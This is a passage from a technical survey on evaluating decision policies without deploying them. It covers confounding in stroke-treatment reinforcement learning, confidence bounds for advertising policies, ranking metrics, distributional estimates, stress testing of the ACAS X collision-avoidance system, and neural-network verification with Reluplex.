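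Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. The evidence for this is weaker than for insulin, because no one knows the true value of any of these policies. Some of the reported confidence intervals also look wrong. One policy has an FQE score of 94.38, which is outside its 95% confidence interval of 94.69 to 94.90.

### Stroke treatment and the patient's starting condition

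Accurate timing does not remove confounding, which occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Rhee studied confounding using a South Korean registry of stroke patients. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted to 20 large hospitals after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six drug combinations at two points, soon after the stroke and at discharge. The drugs included antiplatelets and anticoagulants to prevent clots and statins to lower cholesterol.

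The main outcome was the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The standard reward was minus the score divided by 6, with an extra penalty for death, a bonus for a very good recovery and a small reward for early improvement. Rhee used FQE to estimate the difference in value between a policy trained with CQL and the doctors' choices.

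With this reward, the policy appeared slightly better than the doctors, by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty for patients who became clearly worse within 72 hours, and the apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One Rankin point is worth 1/6, so the larger gain is only about 0.06 points per patient. But a p-value that small could persuade a reader that the policy was better.

As in the sepsis records, sicker patients tend to receive more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes. Suppose half the patients have mild strokes and end with a Rankin score of 1, while the rest have severe strokes and end with a 4. Drugs A and B have no effect, but doctors give A to 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones, and B to everyone else. Patients on A then average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 3.4 for B. If the evaluation does not fully account for severity, a policy of always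 giving A seems to improve the average from 2.5 to 1.6.

To remove the effect of severity, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 facts known at the start, none of them about the treatments being compared. The model explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The new reward depended on how the patient did compared with the prediction:

adjusted reward = −(actual score − predicted score) / 6

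In the example, the predictions are 1 and 4, so every patient has an adjusted reward of zero and drug A's advantage disappears. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Standard, with penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Adjusted outcome, no penalty | 0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
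| Adjusted outcome, unadjusted penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Adjusted outcome and penalty | 0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| One-year outcome | 0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| Adjusted one-year outcome | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

Adjusting both parts reduced the gain from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), a gain that chance could easily explain. Adjusting only the final outcome made the policy look worse than the doctors.

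### Why the adjustment changed the result

Subtracting a prediction based on the patient's starting condition should not change a comparison between two fixed policies, because both start with the same patients and the subtraction changes both values by the same amount. If FQE had correctly separated the effects of severity and treatment, the difference between the policies would have stayed the same.

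One likely reason for the change is that FQE did not fully separate them. Its state contained 421 features, fewer than the 743 in the outcome model, and even with those features, the function it fitted may not have captured all the effects of severity. Subtracting the predicted outcome leaves much less variation due to severity for FQE to model, so its errors in modeling that variation affect the estimate less. Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding".

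But the drop from 0.0101 to 0.0025 is only a rough measure of this bias. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, so the two numbers describe different policies. The adjusted three-month reward also left out the separate penalty for death and the bonus for a very good recovery. The one-year analysis avoids this second problem because neither of its rewards included those terms. Its gain fell from 0.0133 to about zero, which is stronger evidence that severity was responsible.

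A simpler analysis that did not use reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Rhee compared predicted outcomes with and without a statin and found an apparent benefit of 0.0355. The adjustment reduced this benefit by 75%, to 0.0088. Among patients for whom both choices were reasonably common, the reduction was 90%.

### Why the sensitivity check missed the problem

Rhee also calculated an E-value, as Kalimouttou and colleagues did in the vasopressin study. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, compared with 1.46 in that study. Few unrecorded factors could have associations that strong, so confounding seemed unlikely to explain the gain.

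The E-value did not reveal the problem because it is designed for factors missing from the records. Stroke severity was recorded, and the bias came from how the reward and the evaluation handled it.

The number was also much less reassuring than it looked. E-values require a risk ratio, and FQE produces a difference in average reward. Rhee converted one to the other with the formula

risk ratio = exp(|estimated gain| / standard error)

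which turned a gain of 0.06 Rankin points into a risk ratio of about 9.4. The ratio grows whenever the standard error shrinks, even if the gain stays the same. With two other ways of calculating the standard error, the E-value was about 36 or 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is not standard and describes the results as upper bounds. A high E-value from this formula mostly reflects a precise estimate, so it provides little protection even against unrecorded factors.

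### Whether the adjustment removed a real benefit

The adjustment can remove part of a drug's real effect. If nearly all patients of a certain kind receive a helpful drug, a model that predicts their outcome from their starting condition will include the drug's benefit in its prediction. Subtracting the prediction then removes that benefit from the reward. The risk is serious in this registry because about 90% of patients received a statin.

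Rhee tested this by adding treatment effects of known size to artificial outcomes and repeating the adjustment. The adjustment removed 24% to 26% of the effect. A theoretical calculation gave 27%, so Rhee divided the adjusted gain of 0.0033 by 0.73 to correct for the loss. The result, about 0.0045, is still less than 3% of a Rankin point. Both checks assume that the drug helps everyone equally, and the loss could be larger if the drug mainly helps certain patients.

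These figures do not rule out a real gain. If the whole original gain of 0.0069 had been real, a 27% loss would have left about 0.0050. That is above the 0.0033 Rhee found but well within the confidence interval, which extends to 0.0077. The evidence for an improvement was therefore fragile, and any average improvement was probably very small. Rhee recommends the adjustment as a stress test, not as a measure of how much a treatment helps.

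A policy had little room to improve on the doctors in this setting. The specialist hospitals mostly followed the same guidelines, and over 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, were already on anticoagulants. About 98% of the recorded features were the same at both decisions, so a policy had almost no new information to act on at discharge. The drugs mainly prevent further strokes, which a three-month disability score measures poorly. A separate analysis of repeat ischemic strokes found no significant reduction in any of three drug comparisons.

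Rhee also excluded about 4,900 patients with no three-month score, who had more severe strokes on average. Rhee ran only one algorithm with the full set of adjusted rewards, and the study covers a single registry whose patient records are not public. Repeating the test on other registries would show whether the problem is common, particularly in hospitals where doctors' treatment choices vary more.

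### How many policies reach a trial

A prospective trial avoids many of these problems because it applies the policy to new patients and measures the results directly, but such trials are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care published between 2016 and 2026. In 45 of them, researchers evaluated their policies only on past records. Two others used a simulator, and three included a prospective trial in people.

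Those three trials concerned blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery. The diabetes trial was a proof of concept and the incontinence trial was a pilot. In 43 of the 50 studies, the researchers used data resampled into regular time steps.

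## Digital marketing: deciding from logs whether to release a policy

A company can try a new advertising policy on its website far more easily than a hospital can try a new treatment policy on patients. But a bad policy loses sales for as long as the test runs, so companies use their logs to decide which policies are worth testing. The software that chooses the ads can record the exact probability of each choice, whereas evaluators working from medical records have to estimate the probabilities of treatment choices.

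Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied this decision in a simulator built from a Fortune 50 company's website data. Each simulated visitor sees up to 20 ads. Before each ad, the policy receives 31 numbers describing the visitor and chooses between two groups of ads. A click earns one point. Under the current policy, visitors clicked on about 0.38% of ads, for an average return of 0.0765 clicks per visitor. The new policy averaged 0.086, about 12% higher, but a company with only the current policy's logs would not know that.

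The researchers wanted a lower bound on the new policy's value that would be correct at least 95% of the time. If the company releases the new policy only when this bound is higher than the current policy's value, it has at most a 5% chance of releasing a worse one.

### Why ordinary bounds fail

Let X be a logged episode's return multiplied by its importance weight. The average of X over many episodes estimates the new policy's value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to bound an average, states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

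value ≥ X̄ − b√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here X̄ is the average of n weighted returns, and b is the largest value X could take. Suppose the new policy is up to three times as likely as the old one to choose a particular ad. Over 20 ads, the weight could reach 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. An episode with that weight will probably never occur, but b must still be large enough to cover it.

Thomas and colleagues illustrated the problem using 100,000 episodes of MountainCar, with returns scaled to between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is useless for a value that cannot be negative. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the sample variance and depends less on the largest possible weighted return, gave −129,703.

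Their solution was to replace every X above a threshold c with c itself. Lowering some of the numbers can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the original one. If Y is the truncated value and V is its sample variance, the new bound is

value ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

With c = 100 and 100,000 episodes, the last term is only about 0.009. A lower threshold removes more of the real average, while a higher one makes the last term larger. The best threshold for MountainCar was around 100, which gave a bound of 0.154. Choosing the threshold and calculating the bound from the same episodes would invalidate the guarantee, so the researchers used 5% of the episodes to choose the threshold and the rest to calculate the bound.

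### How much data the advertising test needed

With 2 million logged episodes, the lower bound on the new advertising policy's performance was 0.077, just above the current policy's 0.0765. That was enough to conclude that the new policy was better, but not that the gain was worth the cost of switching. With 5 million episodes, the bound rose to 0.0803, about 5% above the current policy's value. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, which was too low to show any improvement.

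The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so 2 million episodes was a realistic number. A live test would need far fewer episodes. If clicks are roughly independent, showing each policy to about 11,000 visitors would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level. But logs make it possible to evaluate the new policy before any visitor sees it.

The bound holds even if the new policy would show ads that the old one never did. Importance sampling leaves out the clicks that those ads would earn, and since clicks cannot be negative, this can only lower the estimate. In the sepsis records, dividing by the sum of the weights removed this protection. The guarantee assumes, however, that future visitors will behave like past ones. Companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because behavior changes, and a simulator that never changes cannot show how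 much those changes in behavior matter.

### Bootstrap bounds

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the same three researchers compared the truncation bound with two approximate bounds. One used a t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns is roughly normally distributed. The other took a low percentile of bootstrap averages, with a correction for skewed data.

They first tested all three on samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution, allowing a 5% error rate. The truncation bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at each size, which means that it was lower than it needed to be and so takes more data to approve a good policy. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and rose toward it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's was close to 5% throughout.

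The researchers then built the bounds into an algorithm that searches for a better policy and releases it only if it passes the test. With the bootstrap, the algorithm found improvements from as few as 50 episodes. With the truncation bound, it needed 900 episodes on MountainCar, or 400 with an extra step to limit overfitting. On MountainCar, fewer than 0.6% of the released policies were worse than the starting one, whichever bound was used.

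These results support using the bootstrap when a mistake is tolerable, but importance weights can be much more skewed than the test distribution. In a sample of 2,000 from that distribution, the largest number is typically about five times the average, while the largest weighted return in the earlier MountainCar data was over 1,600 times the average. A bootstrap cannot resample a large weight that never appeared in the logs, and missing such a weight makes the estimate too low. This is fairly safe for a lower bound on clicks, but it would make a dangerous policy look safe if the estimate were an upper bound on harm.

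### Ranking many candidates

The 5% error rate applies to a test of one policy. If a company tests 20 policies that are all slightly worse than the current one, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* avoids this by using a fifth of the logs to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. A company could instead test all 20 at an error rate of 0.25% each, which would make the variance term in the truncation bound about 35% larger.

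Researchers use several measures of how well an estimator chooses candidates. The following values, in clicks per 1,000 visitors, are invented.

| Policy | True value | Estimator X | Estimator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 95 |
| B | 85 | 88 | 82 |
| C (current policy) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| E | 40 | 50 | 88 |

Rank correlation compares the estimated order with the true one. If d is the difference between a policy's true and estimated ranks, and there are n policies, Spearman's version is

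1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

X swaps A and B, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Y puts E second instead of last, so Σd² is 12 and the correlation is 0.4.

Regret at k is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the best policy among the estimator's top k. X ranks B first, so its regret at 1 is 90 − 85 = 5, while Y ranks A first and has zero regret at 1. Both rank A in their top two, so both have zero regret at 2. X is better by rank correlation, but Y is better for a company that will release the top-ranked policy without further testing.

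*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) used these measures to compare estimators on two groups of simulated control tasks, RL Unplugged and D4RL. In RL Unplugged, the recorded data covered a wide range of behavior, and the candidate policies came from algorithms trained on the same data. In D4RL, the data came from more varied and sometimes narrower sources, and the policies were trained separately. The rank correlation was 0.69 on RL Unplugged and 0.25 on D4RL.

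On RL Unplugged, FQE and learned models of the environment ranked policies much better than importance sampling did. On D4RL, a version of FQE had the lowest regret at 1, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation had higher rank correlations. The learned models failed by giving all the policies similar values, while FQE failed by greatly overestimating poor ones, which is more dangerous because it can rank a poor policy first. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* found that FQE's estimates were negatively correlated with true returns on 15 of its 32 tasks.

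Candidate policies are often harder to rank the more they differ from the policy that produced the data. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported a rank correlation above 0.9 on most tasks for two algorithms that keep a policy close to the recorded behavior, and a lower correlation for an algorithm without that restriction.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) examines the simpler decision of who should receive a limited number of equally expensive treatments. It argues that a fair test must evaluate all the candidate policies on the same log, because an organization has only one. With a shared log, estimators based on predictive models identified the best policy more often than importance weighting did, but with seven candidates, importance weighting had slightly lower regret.

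Both results can be true because regret also depends on the size of the mistakes. An estimator that picks the best policy 80% of the time and loses 20 points the rest of the time has an average regret of 4, while one that picks the best policy 60% of the time and loses 5 points the rest of the time has an average regret of 2. The comparison also depended on how the researchers measured the true values. The predictive models did much better on datasets with exact values, but worse on those where the "true" values were weighted estimates from randomized trials.

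### The cost of testing poor policies

Companies often use logs to shortlist policies and then compare them in an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to different policies. Regret at k is calculated from the best policy on the shortlist and doesn't measure how bad the others are. In the example above, both estimators have zero regret at 2, but Y's shortlist includes E, which earns half as many clicks as the current policy.

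Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a measure that includes this risk, adapted from the Sharpe ratio used to judge investments:

SharpeRatio@k = (best true value in the top k − current policy's value) / standard deviation of the true values in the top k

X's top two policies are worth 90 and 85, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so its ratio is (90 − 80)/2.5 = 4. Y's top two are worth 90 and 40, with a standard deviation of 25, so its ratio is 0.4.

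If the company shows E to 10,000 visitors, it loses 400 clicks compared with the current policy. Policy A gains 10 clicks per 1,000 visitors, so it would make up the loss after 40,000 visitors, which a busy site can get in a few hours. A hospital could not make up for harm to patients in a trial this way.

Kiyohara and colleagues tested five estimators on seven control tasks, using ten random seeds for each task. The estimator with the highest SharpeRatio@5 differed from the one with the highest rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, and from the one with the lowest regret@1 in 59 trials. On MountainCar, an estimator that scored well on both regret and average squared error chose some of the worst policies once the shortlist was longer than three.

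Disagreement does not by itself show that the new measure is better, and dividing by the standard deviation can produce strange rankings. Suppose one estimator selects policies worth 100 and 84, another selects policies worth 84 and 83, and the current policy is still worth 80. The first shortlist is clearly better, but its ratio is 20/8 = 2.5, while the second's is 4/0.5 = 8. The formula counts any spread as risk, even when every policy on the shortlist is better than the current one. The ratio is also undefined for a shortlist of one, whose standard deviation is zero. Reporting the best and worst values on the shortlist separately would avoid both problems.

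### Choosing the estimator itself

Since no estimator is always best, an evaluator also has to choose one. Even within FQE, different network sizes and learning rates can give very different answers. An obvious test is to see how well each version's predictions fit held-out logs. If Q(s,a) is the predicted return, its error on one recorded step is

e = Q(s,a) − r − γQ(s′,π(s′))

The version with the smallest average e² can be the wrong one to choose. Suppose that after the first ad, a visitor is equally likely to become interested, which leads to a return of 10, or to lose interest, which leads to a return of 0. The correct predictions are 5 before the ad, then 10 or 0 after it. With no discounting and no reward at the first step, these predictions give an e² of 25 at the first step and 0 at the second, for an average of 12.5. Another version that predicts 6 before the ad, then 8 or 3 after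 it, has an e² of 4 or 9 at each step, for an average of 6.5. Its average is lower even though all its predictions are wrong, because its two later predictions are closer together, so chance produces smaller errors at the first step.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid this by averaging the errors before removing their signs, which lets the chance differences cancel out. They compare every version i with every other version j. If h is the difference between their predictions, Qᵢ − Qⱼ, version i's score against j is

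|average of h(s,a) × eᵢ| − ¼ |average of h(s,a) × (h(s,a) − γh(s′,π(s′)))|

The method selects the version whose highest score is lowest. The subtracted term limits how much a very bad version j can raise the scores of the others. In the example, the correct predictions have a highest score of zero and the wrong ones about 2.6, so the method selects the correct ones.

On 60 tests with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this method's choices had an average error of 1.78 in the estimated policy value, compared with 6.75 for choosing by squared error. The improvement was much smaller on 220 tests using policies from Fu and colleagues' benchmark, where the average error was 60% of the range between the best and worst policies, compared with 73% for squared error and 59% for an older tournament method. Someone who knew that range and always guessed its midpoint would be off by at most 50%.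 A good selection method therefore helps only if at least one of the versions is accurate.

### Estimating the whole distribution of returns

All of these methods estimate a policy's average return, but the same logs can also show how its returns would be distributed. To estimate the probability that the new policy's return is at most x, the evaluator adds up the weights of the logged episodes with returns of x or less and divides by the number of episodes:

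F̂(x) = (1/N) Σ wᵢ × 1[Gᵢ ≤ x]

Repeating this for every x gives the cumulative distribution function, from which the evaluator can calculate the median, the CVaR or any other summary. Huang and colleagues developed this approach for single decisions in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021), and Chandak and colleagues developed it for sequences of decisions in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021).

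CVaR would reveal little about the advertising policies. They average fewer than 0.09 clicks per visitor, so over 90% of visitors never click, and the worst 10% of returns are all zero under either policy. CVaR is more useful when a decision can lose money. Suppose a shop has logs for 1,000 customers from a policy that gives coupons to 10% of customers at random, and a new policy would give them to 50%.

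| Outcome | Logged customers | Weight | Estimated share under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupon, profit of 2 | 900 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Coupon, profit of 10 | 80 | 5 | 40% |
| Coupon, loss of 20 | 20 | 5 | 10% |

The estimated average profit per customer is 3 under the new policy and 2.2 under the current one. But the CVaR at 10% is a loss of 20 under the new policy and only 2.4 under the current one, because only 2% of customers cause a loss under the current policy.

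Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, estimate the distribution without importance weights. Their method resembles FQE, but the network also takes a number τ between 0 and 1 and predicts the corresponding quantile of the return. For τ = 0.1, it predicts the return that only 10% of episodes fall below. In each round, the target for a recorded step is

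y = r + γf(s′, a′, u)

where f is the previous round's prediction, a′ is the new policy's next action and u is a random number between 0 and 1. Choosing u at random makes the prediction a random draw from the estimated distribution of future returns. The method then fits the new predictions with a loss that treats errors in the two directions differently. For τ = 0.1, predicting one point too high costs 0.9 and predicting one point too low costs 0.1, so the best prediction is the 10% quantile. Averaging the predictions for all τ below 0.1 gives the CVaR at 10%.

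Kuang and colleagues prove that their method can estimate the whole distribution with the same sample size that conventional methods need for the mean alone. The proof does not guarantee that the tail is estimated as accurately as the mean, because they measure error with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between the true and estimated quantiles. If the average gap is 0.5 points and all of it lies in the worst 1% of returns, the CVaR at 1% can be wrong by 50 points.

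### Why tail estimates need more overlap

In the coupon example, the new policy's CVaR depends on just 20 customers. If its true probability of a loss is p, and the logged episodes with losses have a weight of W, the standard error of the estimated probability is

√((Wp − p²) / N)

With p = 0.1, W = 5 and N = 1,000, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Testing the new policy directly on 1,000 customers would reduce it to 0.9 points, because every weight would be 1. The shop would need about 5,400 logged customers to match that precision.

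The problem grows quickly when a bad outcome requires several decisions in a row. For example, a large loss might occur only after a customer receives five coupons. The new policy gives five coupons to one customer in 32, while the current policy gives them to one in 100,000, so each such customer in the logs has a weight of 3,125. Logs good enough to estimate the average may contain no such customers.

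A competent current policy makes this worse by avoiding the actions most likely to cause disasters. Truncating the weights does not help, because it reduces the influence of the recorded disasters. If the current policy never takes a dangerous action, a cautious evaluator can assign the probability missing from the weights to the worst possible outcome.

A company can also change how it collects its logs. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies which policies produce the most useful data for later evaluations. Choosing high-reward actions more often reduces the variance of the estimates, but it can leave too little data on other actions that a new policy might take. In the coupon example, giving coupons to 30% of customers instead of 10% would reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to about 1.3. During data collection, it would also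 raise the expected number of losses from 20 to 60 per 1,000 customers.

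## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for failures and proving their absence

Near collisions between aircraft are so rare that flight records contain little evidence about how a collision avoidance system handles them. Engineers can simulate millions of dangerous encounters instead, but even a large random sample may miss unusual failures. Researchers have therefore developed programs that search simulated encounters for failures, and others that try to prove mathematically that a particular failure cannot happen.

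Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Experts wrote its rules by hand, assuming that pilots would obey. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed a controller's conflicting instruction. TCAS did not reverse its advice. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a replacement, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a table optimized by computer.

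### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and the penalty for each step. The penalty is large for a near collision and small for an alert or a change of advice, such as a reversal from climb to descend. The computer then uses dynamic programming, working backward from the moment of a possible collision.

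Suppose an aircraft's altitude relative to the other aircraft is measured in whole levels, and being at level 0 at the final moment carries a penalty of 1,000. Without an alert, the aircraft stays at its level with probability 0.6, moves up one level with probability 0.2 and moves down one level with probability 0.2. A climb alert carries a penalty of 10 and moves the aircraft up one level with probability 0.8, up two with probability 0.1 and not at all with probability 0.1. A descend alert works the same way but moves the aircraft down.

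One step before the end, an aircraft at level 0 has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 without an alert and 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110 with one. Alerting is better, so the state's cost is 110. The same calculation gives a cost of 10 at levels 1 and −1, and zero at level 2. Two steps before the end, the expected cost at level 0 is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 10 = 70 without an alert and 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 + 0.1 × 0 = 29 with one. At level 2, the expected cost without an alert is 2, so it is better not to alert.

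The real model needed up to 10 million states, but the calculation took only about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. In flight, the system estimates the aircraft's state every second and looks up the best action.

The ACAS X table is a policy that minimizes the average penalty in a model, although it was not learned by trial and error. Evaluators can therefore test it in the same ways as a learned policy, and it can fail for the same reasons. In simulations of approaches to parallel runways, for example, an early version of ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS because its designers had not modeled such approaches.

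ACAS X performs well on average. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, cite a test of 75 million simulated encounters in which the probability of a near collision was 0.0363% with ACAS X and 0.0436% with TCAS. A near collision means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These averages do not show which encounters still end in near collisions, or why.

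### A second agent that looks for failures

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and others introduced in 2015, uses reinforcement learning to find encounters in which a collision avoidance system fails. A second agent controls the disturbances in the simulator, which can include wind, sensor noise and the behavior of pilots. It earns reward for causing a failure through a likely sequence of disturbances. Likelihood matters because some failure is almost always possible. For example, no system can prevent a collision if a pilot dives at another aircraft at the last moment, but designers learn little from such a case.

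The reward has three parts:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the episode ends in a near collision
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point
- log p(x|s) at every earlier step, where p(x|s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in a near collision, the most likely one earns the highest total. For example, a path that needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each has a log total of about −6.9, compared with about −13.8 if each has a probability of 0.01. The distance penalty helps before the search has found a failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 6,000.

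Lee and colleagues had only a compiled version of ACAS X, whose internal state they could not read or save. The agent therefore chose the seed for the simulator's random numbers at each step. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the agent could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there.

To choose the seeds, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. At a point that the search has visited N times, it tries a new random seed if it has tried fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 there, which is about 25 after 100 visits. Otherwise it picks the known seed with the highest value of

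Q + c√(log N / n)

Q is the average total reward that followed the seed, n is the number of times the search has used it, and c was 100. After 100 visits, a seed with an average of −300 from four tries scores about −193, while one with an average of −250 from 50 tries scores about −220. The search picks the seed with fewer tries, since its poor average may be bad luck. When the search reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point, finishes the encounter with random seeds and updates the averages along the path.

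### The encounters it found

The researchers ran this search from 100 starting positions with two aircraft, all likely to lead to a near collision, and found near collisions from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. They found none in the two-aircraft encounters when they used ordinary random simulation with the same computing time.

In these experiments, the sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed a first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled only how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. The pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft, and climbed toward it.

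The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, sending messages that tell one not to climb and the other not to descend. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Other failures were less informative. Some required a pilot to maneuver sharply against the advice before obeying it. Others required a sudden dive or climb toward a nearby aircraft, which Lee and colleagues consider even rarer than their model implies. Real pilots get an early warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. A "likely" path is therefore only as realistic as the model of disturbances. The densities also allow only comparisons between paths, so estimating the chance of a failure per flight requires other methods.

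### Comparing the new system with the old one

A regulator may also want to know whether a new system fails where the old one would have succeeded. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues ran two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The agent gained R_E if ACAS X failed and lost R_E if TCAS failed. If a system did not fail, a larger miss distance lowered the agent's reward for ACAS X and raised it for TCAS. The reward also included the log likelihoods from both simulators.

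The researchers searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. In one of the more likely cases, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS alerted both aircraft early enough, but ACAS X waited too long. ACAS X generally alerts later to avoid unnecessary alarms, and these cases show that doing so can lead to a near collision.

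When the researchers reversed the roles, they found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed. In one, TCAS changed its advice as the aircraft crossed in altitude, and the pilots' delays caused the aircraft to cross three times before a near collision.

Comparing 28 with 39 gives weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, because several paths can come from one starting position. The failures came from 10 starting positions for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If the two searches were equally likely to succeed, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The millions of random encounters are much better evidence about overall safety, while the search is better for learning how each system fails.

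### What a search can establish

Any failure the search finds did occur in the simulator, and anyone with the seeds can replay it, but engineers still have to judge whether it could happen in the air. If the search finds nothing, a failure may still exist. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe or whether the search had missed a failure. Because the search can miss failures, the most likely one it finds may not be the most likely one that exists.

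The method needs only a simulator, so it works on many kinds of systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports a predicted flight path that overshot its waypoint by about three nautical miles. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

### Proving a property of a neural network

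Ruling out a failure requires a proof that covers every possible input. Much of this work uses ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which gives advice on turning. Its table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for typical aircraft computers, so its developers trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 MB, to imitate an early version of the table. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, which is divided into nine values.

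Each network receives the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. One concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching:

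- **Inputs:** a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and heading almost directly toward the aircraft, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder
- **Required output:** "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

The solver searches for an input that meets the first condition and violates the second. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in that range, including those between the points a test would sample.

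The difficulty comes from the network's 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of earlier values and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Fixing which case applies to every unit reduces the network to a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases.

A tiny network shows how a solver can avoid most of them. Let

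a = max(0, x − 1), b = max(0, x + 2), y = b − 2a

and suppose we want to prove that y stays below 3.5 when x is between 0 and 3. Since x + 2 is always positive, b is simply x + 2 and needs no split. But x − 1 can have either sign. Treating a and b as independent gives only y ≤ 5, because b can be as high as 5 and a as low as 0. So the solver splits on a:

- If x ≤ 1, then a = 0 and y = x + 2, which is at most 3.
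- If x ≥ 1, then a = x − 1 and y = 4 − x, which is also at most 3.

Together the two cases prove the property.

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a unit's output not to match its input. It repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a unit only after five repairs. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, so splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

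| Property | Networks | Result | Time, excluding timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 hours |
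| Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3 hours |
| Six properties, each for one network | 6 | 4 proofs, 1 counterexample, 1 timeout | 100 hours |

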